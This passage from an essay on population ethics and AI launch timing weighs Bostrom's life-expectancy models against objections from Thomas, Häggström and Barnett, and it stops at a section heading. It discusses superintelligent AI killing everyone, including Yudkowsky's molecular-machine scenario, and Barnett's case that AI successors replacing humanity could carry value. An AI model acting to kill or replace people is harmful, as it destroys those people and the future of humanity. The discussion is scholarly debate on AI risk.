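According to Thomas, the usual explanation is that a child who suffers has a complaint about being created, but a child who would have been happy and is never created has none. If so, the people killed in an extinction would have a complaint, but the generations that would have followed would not.

Thomas distinguishes between hard and soft versions of the view. On the hard version, creating good lives cannot justify making people who exist anyway worse off. If waiting in the ten-year case would benefit only living people and people who would otherwise never exist, developers should launch now, because waiting would lead to 190 million extra deaths. On the soft version, the future lives can justify waiting but cannot require it, so developers may do either. These conclusions consider only well-being, not any rights that the launch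 might violate.

The asymmetry can also make human survival look bad. Among 10²³ future people, some would surely have terrible lives. If one in a million did, waiting would add 5 × 10¹⁵ bad lives in expectation. If good lives never counted against bad ones, this would be an overwhelming reason to prefer extinction. Thomas avoids this conclusion with a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert between reasons that require an action and reasons that merely justify it. Most people's good lives might justify creating a population that includes some bad lives, even if nobody is obliged to create it.

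Uncertainty causes a similar problem. No parent can be sure that a child will have a good life. If a tiny chance of a bad life counts against having a child and the large chance of a good one counts for nothing, nobody should have children. Thomas suggests judging by how good the child's life would be in expectation.

A more technical difficulty is that the asymmetry can lead to choices that go round in a circle. Thomas gives this example:

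| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | never exists | never exists |
| Option B | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Option C | 95 | 125 | 125 |

B seems better than A, because Adam gains and the two new people have good lives. C seems better than B, because the same people exist and their total is 345 instead of 315. But on the hard version one ought to choose A over C, because in C Adam loses five points to create people nobody was obliged to create. So none of the three options beats both of the others. Standard expected-value reasoning assumes that such circles do not occur. Thomas handles them with methods from voting theory, where different majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Given his work, defenders of the asymmetry can have a theory of risky choices, though it is much more complicated than the total view.

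### Who would exist

Many people will be born whenever advanced AI is launched, but different launch dates would mostly lead to different people being born. This makes it difficult to argue, on a person-affecting view, that future people have a strong interest in the timing. Who exists depends on which sperm fertilises which egg, and a small change in the timing of conception usually results in a different child. Launching advanced AI would affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, hardly anyone born after an early launch would also have been born after a late one.

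Parfit's *non-identity problem* applies here because the timing of the launch affects who is born. Suppose developers launch at once and humanity survives, but with badly designed institutions that leave most people poor. Maya is born in 2095, and her life is hard but worth living. If the developers had waited, her parents would never have met and she would not have been born, so she cannot say that the early launch made her worse off. Someone born after a late launch cannot say that the delay made him worse off either, since he would not have existed if the launch had been early.

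In a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom notes that any action with a significant effect on the future also changes which people will come to exist. He makes an exception for embryos and fetuses, which already exist and may become persons. A view that counts only people who will exist whatever developers decide therefore covers, in practice, few people beyond those now alive.

Bostrom reached a more mixed conclusion for utilitarians who think this way. If nobody now alive could live long enough to benefit from settling space, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a huge disaster but one roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. If technology might extend their lives indefinitely, they would have far more to lose from extinction, but also from dying of old age before the technology arrived. Both speed and safety would then matter, and he examines this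 trade-off in his 2026 paper on AI timing.

Person-affecting views differ over how to treat people like Maya. On a *narrow* view, it does not matter that different people would have had better lives. On a *wide* view, we have a reason to make future lives better even if that changes who lives them. Thomas describes a view that is wide and hard. It counts effects on people who will exist either way. For people who would exist under only one option, it compares equal numbers from each option, and anyone left over counts only if their life is bad. Where there is risk, he uses expected numbers and expected well-being.

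In the ten-year case, suppose a successful early launch leads to ten billion future people whose lives score 50. A successful late launch leads to ten billion different people whose lives score 60, because developers and governments used the extra time well. Allowing for the risk of extinction, the expected number of future people is 9 billion after an early launch and 9.5 billion after a late one. On Thomas's view, the extra half a billion people do not count, since their lives are good. The other nine billion each score ten points more, a gain of 90 billion points. If each of the 190 million extra deaths is a loss of 50 points, living people lose 9.5 billion points, and waiting is much better.

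| | Future lives score 60 after waiting, 50 otherwise | Future lives score 50 either way |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Gain of 120 billion, so wait | Gain of 25 billion, so wait |
| Wide and hard view | Gain of 90 billion, so wait | No gain, so launch now |
| Narrow view | No gain, so launch now | No gain, so launch now |

On the wide view, future lives would only have to improve from 50 to about 51.1 to make waiting better. Someone who thinks there is no reason to create happy people can therefore still support a long delay, if it would make future lives better as well as more likely.

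The narrow view has an implication that is very hard to accept. Suppose a policy is slightly more convenient for living people but leaves the ten billion people of 2200 with lives that score 5, when a different ten billion could have had lives that score 60. The policy makes no individual worse off, so on the narrow view it is better. The wide view avoids this result, but it gives up the explanation that made the asymmetry attractive, since the people at 5 have no complaint. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses the non-identity problem to resist the step from axiological to deontic longtermism when the benefit is a better future.

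Views differ less about lives that are bad for the people who live them. Those people have a complaint about being created, even if nobody could have given them happy lives. Thomas therefore thinks that, on many versions of the asymmetry, living people should make sacrifices to prevent very bad future lives. If an early launch risked a lasting tyranny in which billions suffered, that risk would count against the launch on the narrow view too.

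### The cost of adding up lives

The total view avoids the non-identity problem because it does not depend on who exists. It also never ranks outcomes in a cycle. But it leads to what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that however wonderful the lives in one world are, a world with enough lives barely worth living would be better. Ten billion people whose lives score 80 have a total of 800 billion. A trillion people whose lives score 1, and are barely worth living, have a total of one trillion, so the total view ranks the second world higher.

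Some philosophers accept this. They argue that nobody can properly imagine a trillion lives, or that a life scoring 1 is better than it sounds. Others try to avoid it, but the alternatives also have strange results. If only average well-being matters, adding a person at −40 to a world where everyone is at −50 makes that world better. If a life improves the world only when it scores above 10, as in the example from Broome, a trillion lives scoring 1 make the world worse by nine trillion points, while a billion people in agony at −100 make it worse by only 110 billion. Creating the billion in agony would then be better than creating the trillion whose lives are mildly good.

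A person can find the repugnant conclusion unacceptable and still have an impersonal reason to wait. Future lives with a wellbeing score of 50 would improve the world even on Broome's view that a life must score above a threshold, here 10, to do so. A view that values average wellbeing may not provide the same reason, since making extinction less likely adds people without necessarily making lives better.

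Greaves and MacAskill think longtermism survives most disagreements in population ethics, partly because people could improve the quality of the future as well as its size. A commentary, *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism”*, finds them too confident. It argues that if preventing extinction were no longer a priority, the remaining case for longtermism might have a fairly small margin for error. It also notes that preventing extinction can still be a priority on a person-affecting view, because extinction would kill everyone alive.

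### Can anyone predict the far future?

All of these views assume that people can say something useful about how a decision will affect the far future. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who favours acceleration, doubts that they can. He argues that experts disagree about what a housing regulation will do over 30 years, despite having plenty of data, and that nobody would accept a ruinous war for benefits calculated over the next billion years. He thinks AI policy should rest mainly on predictable effects. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. Bostrom's calculation implies that a one-point reduction would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

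Greaves and MacAskill agree that the expected effects of many decisions fade with time, so their near-term effects matter most. They argue that extinction is an exception because it is a *persistent state*, one the world would be very unlikely to leave. If humanity dies out this century, there will be no humans in the year 3000, and we can know this without forecasting the politics of that time.

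This reply works well for extinction by an asteroid, but Barnett points out that AI systems might build a civilisation after killing everyone. The loss to the future would then depend on what that civilisation was worth. He also doubts that delay would make the eventual arrival of advanced AI any safer. That doubt is harder to answer, because the ten-year case simply assumes that waiting halves the risk.

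Philosophers call the wider problem *cluelessness*. Some of it is harmless. A driver who stops at a traffic light might change who is conceived that night, and so cause a tyrant to be born centuries later. The stop might equally lead to the birth of someone who prevents a war. The driver has no reason to expect either outcome, so they can ignore both. Slowing AI is different because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. It might give researchers time to make the systems safe, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead. These possibilities do not cancel out, and nobody has a reliable way to weigh them.

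The value of survival also depends on whether the future will be good, and *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that people may know little or nothing about this. On a strong version of that view, preventing extinction is less cost-effective than funding some global health charities. The claim of complete ignorance seems too pessimistic, because most people now alive seem glad to be, and a civilisation able to settle other stars could probably give its members decent lives. But even moderate doubt reduces the expected value of survival, and if the future is more likely to be bad than good, a larger future is worse.

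The philosopher David Thorstad thinks longtermists also overestimate the value of reducing existential risk. In *The scope of longtermism* (2021), he accepts that effects on the far future may determine the best option in some choices, but in fewer than longtermists suppose. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he uses Bostrom's claim about a millionth of a percentage point as an example of an inflated estimate. One problem is cumulative risk, the chance of extinction over the whole period. For there to be 10¹⁶ more lives on Earth, humanity has to survive for ten million centuries. If every century carries a 1% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last about 100 more centuries. With ten billion lives in each, that makes 10¹² lives, a ten-thousandth of Bostrom's figure. For humanity to have even a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk per century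 would have to be about seven in a hundred million.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the risk of extinction need not stay high. Space settlement or a benign *singleton*, a single power that controls the world, might make humanity very hard to destroy. According to the reply, it is reasonable to give a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. A 5% chance of 10²³ lives is still 5 × 10²¹ expected lives. But this estimate depends on guesses about a distant civilisation, which are much weaker evidence than the records of past asteroid impacts.

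The disagreement makes no difference to the original ten-year case, because waiting is better if there are more than 3.8 billion future lives. Even with a 20% risk in every later century, humanity could expect about four more centuries and 40 billion lives. Five per cent of that is two billion, more than ten times the extra deaths from waiting. The number of future lives matters more when waiting reduces the risk by less. If ten years of work lowered the risk only from 10% to 9.9%, waiting would lead to about 550 million more expected deaths among the living, and would be better only if there were more than about 550 billion future lives. Launching now would therefore be better if there were 40 billion, but not if there were 10¹⁴.

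### Eight billion people as a rounding error

Barnett's other objection does not depend on predictions. If there might be 10²³ future people, the eight billion now alive are less than a ten-trillionth of everyone who counts, and their interests become negligible. He thinks this is reason enough to reject any theory that gives each potential person significant weight, and says he would do so even if the risk from AI were higher than he believes.

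A longtermist can reply that interests can be outweighed and still matter. Greaves and MacAskill make only a comparative claim, and they deny that the benefits available in the near future are small in themselves. Similarly, a government that buys vaccines for a million children instead of an extremely expensive drug for one patient does not treat that patient as worthless. Nobody thinks the fact that the patient is one person in eight billion refutes public health.

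Barnett could answer that the million children exist and that each would have a complaint if the government ignored them. This answer is reasonable, but it relies again on the person-affecting view and so faces the same difficulties with Maya and the people of 2200. The large numbers make the total view look worse but add little to the argument against it.

The starvation case is more troubling for the total view. Almost everyone would condemn the government that let seven billion people die for a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk. Their reason might be that the future is worth less than the total view implies, or that no government may treat people that way whatever the future is worth. Someone who gives the second reason can accept axiological longtermism and still reject deontic longtermism.

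Giving each future life a small fixed weight is not enough to keep future lives from swamping the lives of people now alive. If a future life counted for one trillionth as much as a living person's, the 5 × 10²¹ lives gained by waiting would still count for as much as five billion living people. Only an upper limit on how much the future can matter would keep the eight billion people now alive from becoming negligible in the sum, however large the future is. Bostrom allows that each extra life might add less value than the one before, but his argument needs at least a significant part of the value to keep adding up.

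A limit replaces an astronomical number with a judgement that people can at least think about, though it can seem arbitrary, because beyond it billions more happy lives would make no difference. In the ten-year case, waiting leads to 190 million extra deaths. Someone who considers the loss of humanity's entire future as bad as the deaths of one billion living people should therefore launch now, since 5% of a billion is 50 million. Someone who considers it as bad as the deaths of all eight billion should wait, since 5% of eight billion is 400 million.

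## What is best for the people now alive

Someone who gives future generations no weight still has to decide when advanced AI should arrive. In a 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom approaches this question by estimating how long and how well people now alive could expect to live under different launch dates.

Bostrom compares the launch to surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe. The patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but without surgery she can expect to live only a few more months. An operation might kill her at once or give her many healthy years. She could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but she might die first. He thinks humanity is in a similar position, since everyone alive will otherwise die, most of them within a few decades.

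### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age. Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average before dying of accidents or other causes.

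If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy after the launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years whenever *x* is below about 97%. At 97%, it is 42 years.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the break-even risk would rise to 67%.

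### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. Bostrom's next model therefore lets the launch happen at any time *t*. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). *P* is the risk of an immediate launch, and *k* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. If the risk falls by 5% of its current level each year, *k* is about 0.051. The number of years a person can expect to live is then:

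E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − Pe^(−kt))/m₁

The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds, and by the 1,400 years that success brings. Expected life is longest where the slope of E(t) is zero, which gives:

best wait = (1/k) × ln[P(k + m₀)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the number in the square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. Under the formula, the best time to launch is as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k). Before that point, another year of safety work adds more to life expectancy than the deaths during that year take away, and after it, the work adds less than they take away.

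If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is after about 8.8 years, when the risk has fallen to 32%.

| Wait | Share of today's people alive at the launch | Risk at the launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 8.8 years | 80% | 32% | 774 |
| 20 years | 61% | 18% | 713 |
| 30 years | 47% | 11% | 611 |

In this model, launching is therefore the best option for the average living person, even with a one-in-three chance that it kills everybody, because they would live only 40 more years if the launch never happened.

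Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. From the same starting risk of 50%, progress of 1% a year is too slow to justify waiting. At 10% a year the best wait is 9.4 years, but at 90% a year it is 1.7 years, because by then researchers have removed nearly all the risk.

The pace of safety work can matter more than the launch date. In the example, choosing the best date instead of launching immediately adds 74 years to life expectancy. Doubling the pace from 5% to 10% a year, and then choosing the best date, adds another 136 years.

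### Does the model make waiting look too costly?

At an annual death rate of 2.5%, about 200 million of the eight billion people now alive would die in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The model gets the average remaining lifespan about right, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people die old. It therefore overstates how many people would die during a wait of ten or twenty years.

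The rule for when to launch also works if the death rate changes over time, as long as one uses the rate at the moment of decision. If the rate stayed at its true current level of about 0.78%, the best wait in the example would be 28 years instead of 8.8, and the risk at launch would be 12%. That wait is too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. More realistically, their death rate might rise to 1.2% by the time of the launch, in which case the best wait would be about 20 years, still more than double the original 8.8, and the risk would be 18%.

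The assumed death rate makes a similar difference in the ten-year case, where developers can launch now at 10% risk or in ten years at 5%. With the model's death rate, launching now gives an average of 1,260 years of life and waiting gives 1,045. If 620 million people die over the decade instead, waiting gives about 1,237. Launching now is still slightly better for the average living person, but a small change in the assumptions could reverse the result.

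### Discounting, better lives and caution

People today may care less about a year of life in the 31st century than about next year. Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year. The rate reflects only a preference for having those years sooner, because the model already includes the chance of dying first. At 3%, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. Discounting therefore lowers the break-even risk for launching now instead of never from 97% to 44%.

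He also considers that life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer, and in his main version it is twice as good. He allows for *risk aversion* by assuming that each extra year adds less value than the one before, and he takes the size of this effect from research on how people value longer lives. The table adds these changes one at a time to the example with 50% initial risk and 5% yearly progress.

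| What the model includes | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait | Risk at the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 44% | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Also life twice as good after success | 72% | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Also risk aversion | 61% | 9.1 years | 31% |

Together, the changes have a small effect on the best wait, because some lengthen it and others shorten it. The break-even risk changes much more, so the 97% figure is a poor summary of what Bostrom's fuller models imply.

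Discounting can also favour speed if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because delay then postpones an improvement people could enjoy soon. If life would only be longer, an impatient person loses little by waiting, since the extra years lie far ahead. Even an unlimited improvement could justify an immediate launch only if the risk was below about 52%, assuming a 3% discount rate and 5% yearly progress in reducing the risk. Above that, waiting is worthwhile because it raises the chance of reaching the better life.

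On the time-relative interest account, a death is less bad if the victim has a weaker mental connection with their future. If that connection halves every 50 years, the effect is similar to discounting at about 1.4% a year. If only length of life counts, the best wait would then be about 12 years.

Bostrom's allowance for caution seems rather small. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and the bet is not worth taking in his model either. But without discounting, the model implies that someone with 40 years left should accept the coin flip if winning meant about 102 more years. Many people with children, or with work they care about, would probably refuse that too.

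With all three adjustments, Bostrom gets the following waits for different starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 32 years | 46 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14 years |
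| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. Someone who puts the initial risk at 80% and expects it to fall by 1% a year should want to wait for three decades, even if they care only about people now alive. An accelerationist who holds a person-affecting view must therefore also believe that the risk is fairly low, or that waiting would do little to reduce it.

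### Pausing at the end

The analysis so far assumes that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects the rate to change once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet released it widely. Until then, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess how later ones will behave. Once the system exists, they can study it directly and use its abilities in their work. He expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown as the easier problems are solved.

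Suppose the risk is 32% when the system is ready. If safety work then reduces the risk by 90% a year, a three-month pause lowers it to 18%. If safety work reduces it by only 5% a year, the same pause lowers it to 31.6%. Well under 1% of living people die during the pause.

Bostrom therefore often recommends a pause of a few months or years at this stage. In some scenarios he also recommends reaching it sooner, a combination he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." For instance, if capable systems would normally arrive in five years, the best plan can be to launch them 3.7 years earlier.

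Another version of the model includes safety tests. At first, the developers do not know whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time, so one pass is only weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a strong sign of danger. The best plan is a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed date. This partly answers Amodei's complaint that people picture AI development as a roll of dice with fixed odds, although the model still assumes that somebody will act on a failed test.

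That assumption may be optimistic. Bostrom says that the leading developer could use its lead over competitors to do extra safety work, but he thinks current leads are only a few months. Companies that have raced to the final stage may find it hardest to stop then, because rivals are close behind and they have a very valuable product ready to sell. He also worries that a government ban might drive development into secret or military projects, or become permanent. An early pause could make people less willing to accept a later one. These are good reasons to plan a late pause carefully, but they do not show that going faster beforehand would make it easier to pause.

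Progress in ordinary medicine would also lengthen the best wait. Bostrom thinks launching in 50 years might make sense if people could be confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence. That wait would harm living people less than a ten-year wait would at present death rates. A commenter on the paper complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it could greatly change his conclusion. The complaint is fair, because he models the pace of AI safety work in far more detail.

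### Economic growth and spending on safety

The economist Charles Jones had already studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant annual chance of causing extinction. In Bostrom's model, most of the danger comes at the launch and waiting reduces it, whereas in Jones's the danger accumulates for as long as the AI runs. A risk of 1% a year, for example, adds up to about 33% over 40 years.

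According to Bostrom's summary, Jones finds that how much risk people should accept from AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as they get richer, and that they should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates. To see why, suppose, as a simplification, that a year of life at today's income is worth 5 points. On one view, each doubling of income adds about 0.7 points, however rich people already are. On another, the gains shrink so quickly that no income could make a year worth more than 6 points. The table shows the highest one-off risk of death worth accepting for each benefit.

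| Benefit if AI succeeds | Each doubling of income adds the same | Gains from income shrink quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the income | 32% | 15% |
| A hundred times the income | 48% | 17% |
| Ten times the income and twice as many years of life | 66% | 58% |

If each addition to income improves people's lives much less than the one before, even enormous wealth justifies only a modest risk of death, because people have to be alive to enjoy it. But each extra year of life can be about as good as the last. The case for accepting a large risk on behalf of living people therefore depends mainly on the prospect of longer lives, and a launch that produced great wealth but no medical breakthrough would justify much less risk.

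The same reasoning supports spending more on safety. In earlier work that Bostrom cites, Jones argued that safety is a luxury good, because as people get richer, each extra purchase matters less to them while an extra year of life matters as much as before. It can then be best to slow growth or redirect research towards saving lives. In the simplified example, someone with 40 years left has 200 points to lose, so reducing their risk of death by one percentage point is worth 2 points. On the first view of money, they should be willing to give up about 18% of their income for ten years to get that reduction. Bostrom's timing model treats the pace of safety progress as given, but if money can speed it up, living people have a strong interest in paying for that, whichever launch date they prefer.

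### Old and young, rich and poor

Unlike the single heart patient, the eight billion people now alive have different prospects, so their interests can differ widely. For example, suppose an 85-year-old man has a 10% chance of dying each year and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year. If only length of life counts, the launch rule implies that he should want a launch as soon as the risk is below about 66%.

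A healthy 20-year-old woman in a rich country already has the death rate assumed for everyone in the model after a successful launch. Waiting another year takes almost nothing off her life expectancy and makes the eventual launch safer. Unless life after the launch would be much better, she should keep waiting until she is old enough for her own death rate to matter. The surgery analogy fits the old man well, but the young woman is more like a healthy person whom a surgeon wants to operate on now for a disease she may develop in 50 years.

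Bostrom thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average, because their life expectancy is lower.

This assumes that the poor would get the treatments. Suppose that only one in ten survivors did, and the rest lived another 40 years. Survivors would then live another 176 years on average, so the break-even risk for launching now instead of never would still be 77%. Yet nine out of ten people would be risking their lives for no extra years. Bostrom mentions that people in the leading country might benefit more, but he leaves such questions outside his paper. These questions matter a great deal to his claim that the poor should want speed.

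*Prioritarians* give more weight to a benefit if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since benefits to the old, the sick and the poor count for more. But an 85-year-old is not obviously worse off than a 20-year-old, because he has already lived much longer, even though he has fewer years left.

Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer makes a person better off in the relevant sense. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment. There is one dose of a drug that would let either of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it. Since both would otherwise die at the same age, this suggests that total lifespan matters more than years already lived. The example does not show that the 85-year-old has a stronger claim than the 20-year-old, who would die at a much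 younger age if the launch went wrong.

The prioritarian argument looks weaker once it includes failed launches. Bostrom judges who is badly off by how they would fare without superintelligence. But if AI killed everyone, a five-year-old would have had one of the shortest lives of anyone now alive. A prioritarian who judges how people's lives actually turn out should give that possibility extra weight, which is a reason for caution.

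Bostrom considers what he calls the "full cup" view, that living beyond about 70 adds little. He accepts that, on this view, it would be best to wait much longer before launch, because a successful launch would bring less benefit and the young would have more to lose. He thinks people find the view attractive mainly because old age now often brings illness and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but not of how much anyone would value their 900th year.

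### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the fraction of people who die. A commenter on the paper pointed out that the model could then favor killing most people to benefit the rest. Suppose killing 97% of living people, about 7.8 billion, would give the other 240 million another 1,400 years each. People would have 42 years left on average instead of 40, so the simplest model ranks this above never launching, just as it does a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

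Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching at any risk below 97% would increase life expectancy under its assumptions, not that a risk that high is acceptable. His later models include other considerations, such as risk aversion, and he noted that some people also object to unequal outcomes. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the measured consequences are the same.

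The commenter answered that the more detailed models have the same problem, with different numbers. In the example with a wait of 8.8 years, launching at 32% risk is equivalent to killing 32% of the people then alive and extending the lives of the rest. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse than the killing, because if it fails nobody is left to rebuild. The commenter concluded that since the killing would be horrible, the gamble must be too.

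The first step is right if only outcomes matter. The second is less secure, because much of the horror comes from what the killers do to their victims, and a gamble may not involve the same wrong. But Bostrom can use this objection only by appealing to something his model leaves out. Before the killers draw lots, each person has the same chance of a long life as in the gamble, so their interests are the same in both cases. Any moral difference has to come from how the deaths would happen. It is then crucial whether developers who switch on a dangerous system are merely letting technology continue, and life expectancy cannot settle that question.

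### Would the launch ever come?

The same commenter worried that following the model might postpone the launch forever. Suppose the best wait under the model is three years. A year later, new people have been born and the average person still has 40 years left to live. If the best wait is still three years then, and every year after that, the launch never happens.

The recommended wait gets shorter as safety work lowers the risk. In the example, the risk starts at 50% and the recommended wait is 8.8 years. After five years, the risk is about 39% and the recommended wait is 3.8 years. After 8.8 years, the risk is 32% and the recommendation is to launch. Each year of waiting shortens the recommended wait by exactly one year, as long as safety work keeps its pace and the death rate stays the same.

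Bostrom notes that launch could still be postponed forever if the people in charge always belonged to a group that benefits from waiting. For example, a council of healthy 20-year-olds that replaced its members as they grew older might choose another year of safety work every year. He also compares the problem to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He expects competition between developers to prevent endless postponement in most cases, but thinks it could happen if a single country or international body controlled the timing.

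### What living people want for their descendants

Häggström objects to how Bostrom frames the question. He is disturbed that a philosopher known for his work on the far future wrote a long paper about the interests of people now alive and left consideration of everyone else for later. He also thinks the paper misrepresents those interests, because people want more than long and pleasant lives.

Bostrom thinks people's wishes on behalf of others roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, for example, while a young man might want an earlier one to save his parents. Häggström replies that this covers only people who already exist, and that the model gives no weight to his concern for future generations. He also suspects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living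 to 1,000. Insisting that they would want the gamble if they understood their own interests would be a kind of paternalism.

The objection is strong even on a person-affecting view. A woman alive now may hope that her family and her language will continue for centuries, and extinction would frustrate that hope. In reply to a similar comment, Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and said that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis. Another commenter argued that most people care mainly about themselves and their living relatives, and pointed to falling birth rates. But a couple who decide against a third child may still care whether anyone has children at all.

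Even a modest concern for descendants can change the result substantially. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the example, they could then wait almost 22 years instead of 8.8, which would lower their life expectancy from 774 years to about 696 and the risk at launch from 32% to 16%. Someone could care far more about their own life than about all later generations and still prefer the longer wait.

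One reader asked what the argument would have meant for earlier generations. Suppose an alchemist in 1400 had an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone another 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all. The average person could expect 70 more years with the elixir, which is more than they could expect without it, so under the simplest model the alchemist should use it. If he had, almost certainly nobody alive today would have existed. Someone who counts only the people of 1400 has to say that this would be no loss at all, which is hard to believe.

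Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a *motte-and-bailey*, in which a writer promotes a bold claim (here, that the world should hurry) but retreats to a modest one when challenged (that hurrying follows from certain assumptions). Bostrom does state his assumptions, and says his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions." In a comment, he said he would neither argue that the person-affecting view is correct nor endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one possible part of a more complicated view.

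However, the paper also makes unqualified statements, such as that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and readers can easily miss the conditions. Clark (February 2026) summarised the argument in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". When a commenter predicted that people would use the paper in this way, Bostrom agreed that it was plausible.

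### Better prospects and permission to act

The models show that a person who cares only about those now alive has no general reason to oppose superintelligence, even if it might kill everyone, because everyone now alive would also die if it were never built. Such a person has no general reason to hurry either. The best date for superintelligence for the average living person could be today or several decades away, depending on the risk, the pace of safety work and how people value distant years.

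An increase in average life expectancy does not give anyone permission to impose the risk. Suppose two companies launch identical systems, each with a 32% chance of killing everyone, one with the agreement of every living person and the other without asking anybody. The expected number of years is the same, so the launches are equally good under the model. People subjected to the second could still complain that the company had no right to gamble with their lives, even if the odds were in their favour.

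A commenter raised a version of this problem, objecting that the surgery analogy leaves the decision to a planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final choice, and that an analysis of the options can help her make it. On this understanding, using his model to inform humanity's choice is like a cardiologist explaining survival rates to a patient. Even if the cardiologist is right that surgery offers the patient her best chance of a long life, it would be wrong to operate if she refused.

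## Whether AI successors could make up for human deaths

A person who cares about future generations can still favour an early launch. Barnett does so because he expects an AI catastrophe to end in *replacement*, meaning that humanity dies and is followed by an AI civilisation that may have value of its own. This is like the case of the hermit and his substitute, except that a whole species is replaced instead of one person.

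### Barnett's argument

Barnett disputes Bostrom's claim that lowering the risk of extinction matters far more than speed. But he accepts it in the case of a giant asteroid, which could kill every human and stop complex life from evolving again. Deflecting the asteroid could therefore save the entire future.

Barnett argues that AI differs from other extinction threats because the systems that killed humanity would still exist afterwards. They would probably build a civilisation, which could spread to other stars as ours might have done. A utilitarian who counts all well-being equally has no reason to care whether it belongs to humans or machines, so Barnett concludes that Bostrom's argument does not apply. That leaves the loss of eight billion lives, which he calls an absolute disaster for the people who die, but a loss of that size can be weighed against the lives AI might save.

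Barnett adds that the danger and the benefits come from the same abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, has described how it might do so with molecular machines as sophisticated as living cells. Such machines, he points out, could also cure ageing. That is a fair point about the technology's potential, but people would get the cure only if they kept control of the systems that make it.

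Barnett illustrates this with a 2% risk of catastrophe that a ten-year pause would halve. At about 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people, or about 8.3% of the population, would die during the pause, while the risk from AI would fall by one percentage point. Even a two-year pause with the same benefit would fail the test, because about 1.7% of people would die during it. A critic who debated him agreed that if future lives count for nothing, a pause has to lower the risk by roughly one percentage point a year to be worthwhile, but expected a pause to lower it by more.

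Barnett also suggests that people who put the risk of extinction below about 15% should prefer acceleration, and that delay would be rational if the risk were very high, such as above 50%. But the level of risk is a poor guide on its own, because the case for delay also depends on how much delay would lower the risk. For example, a one-year delay that lowered the risk from 15% to 10% would lead to about 62 million ordinary deaths and prevent about 400 million expected deaths from AI.

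### How good the successors would have to be

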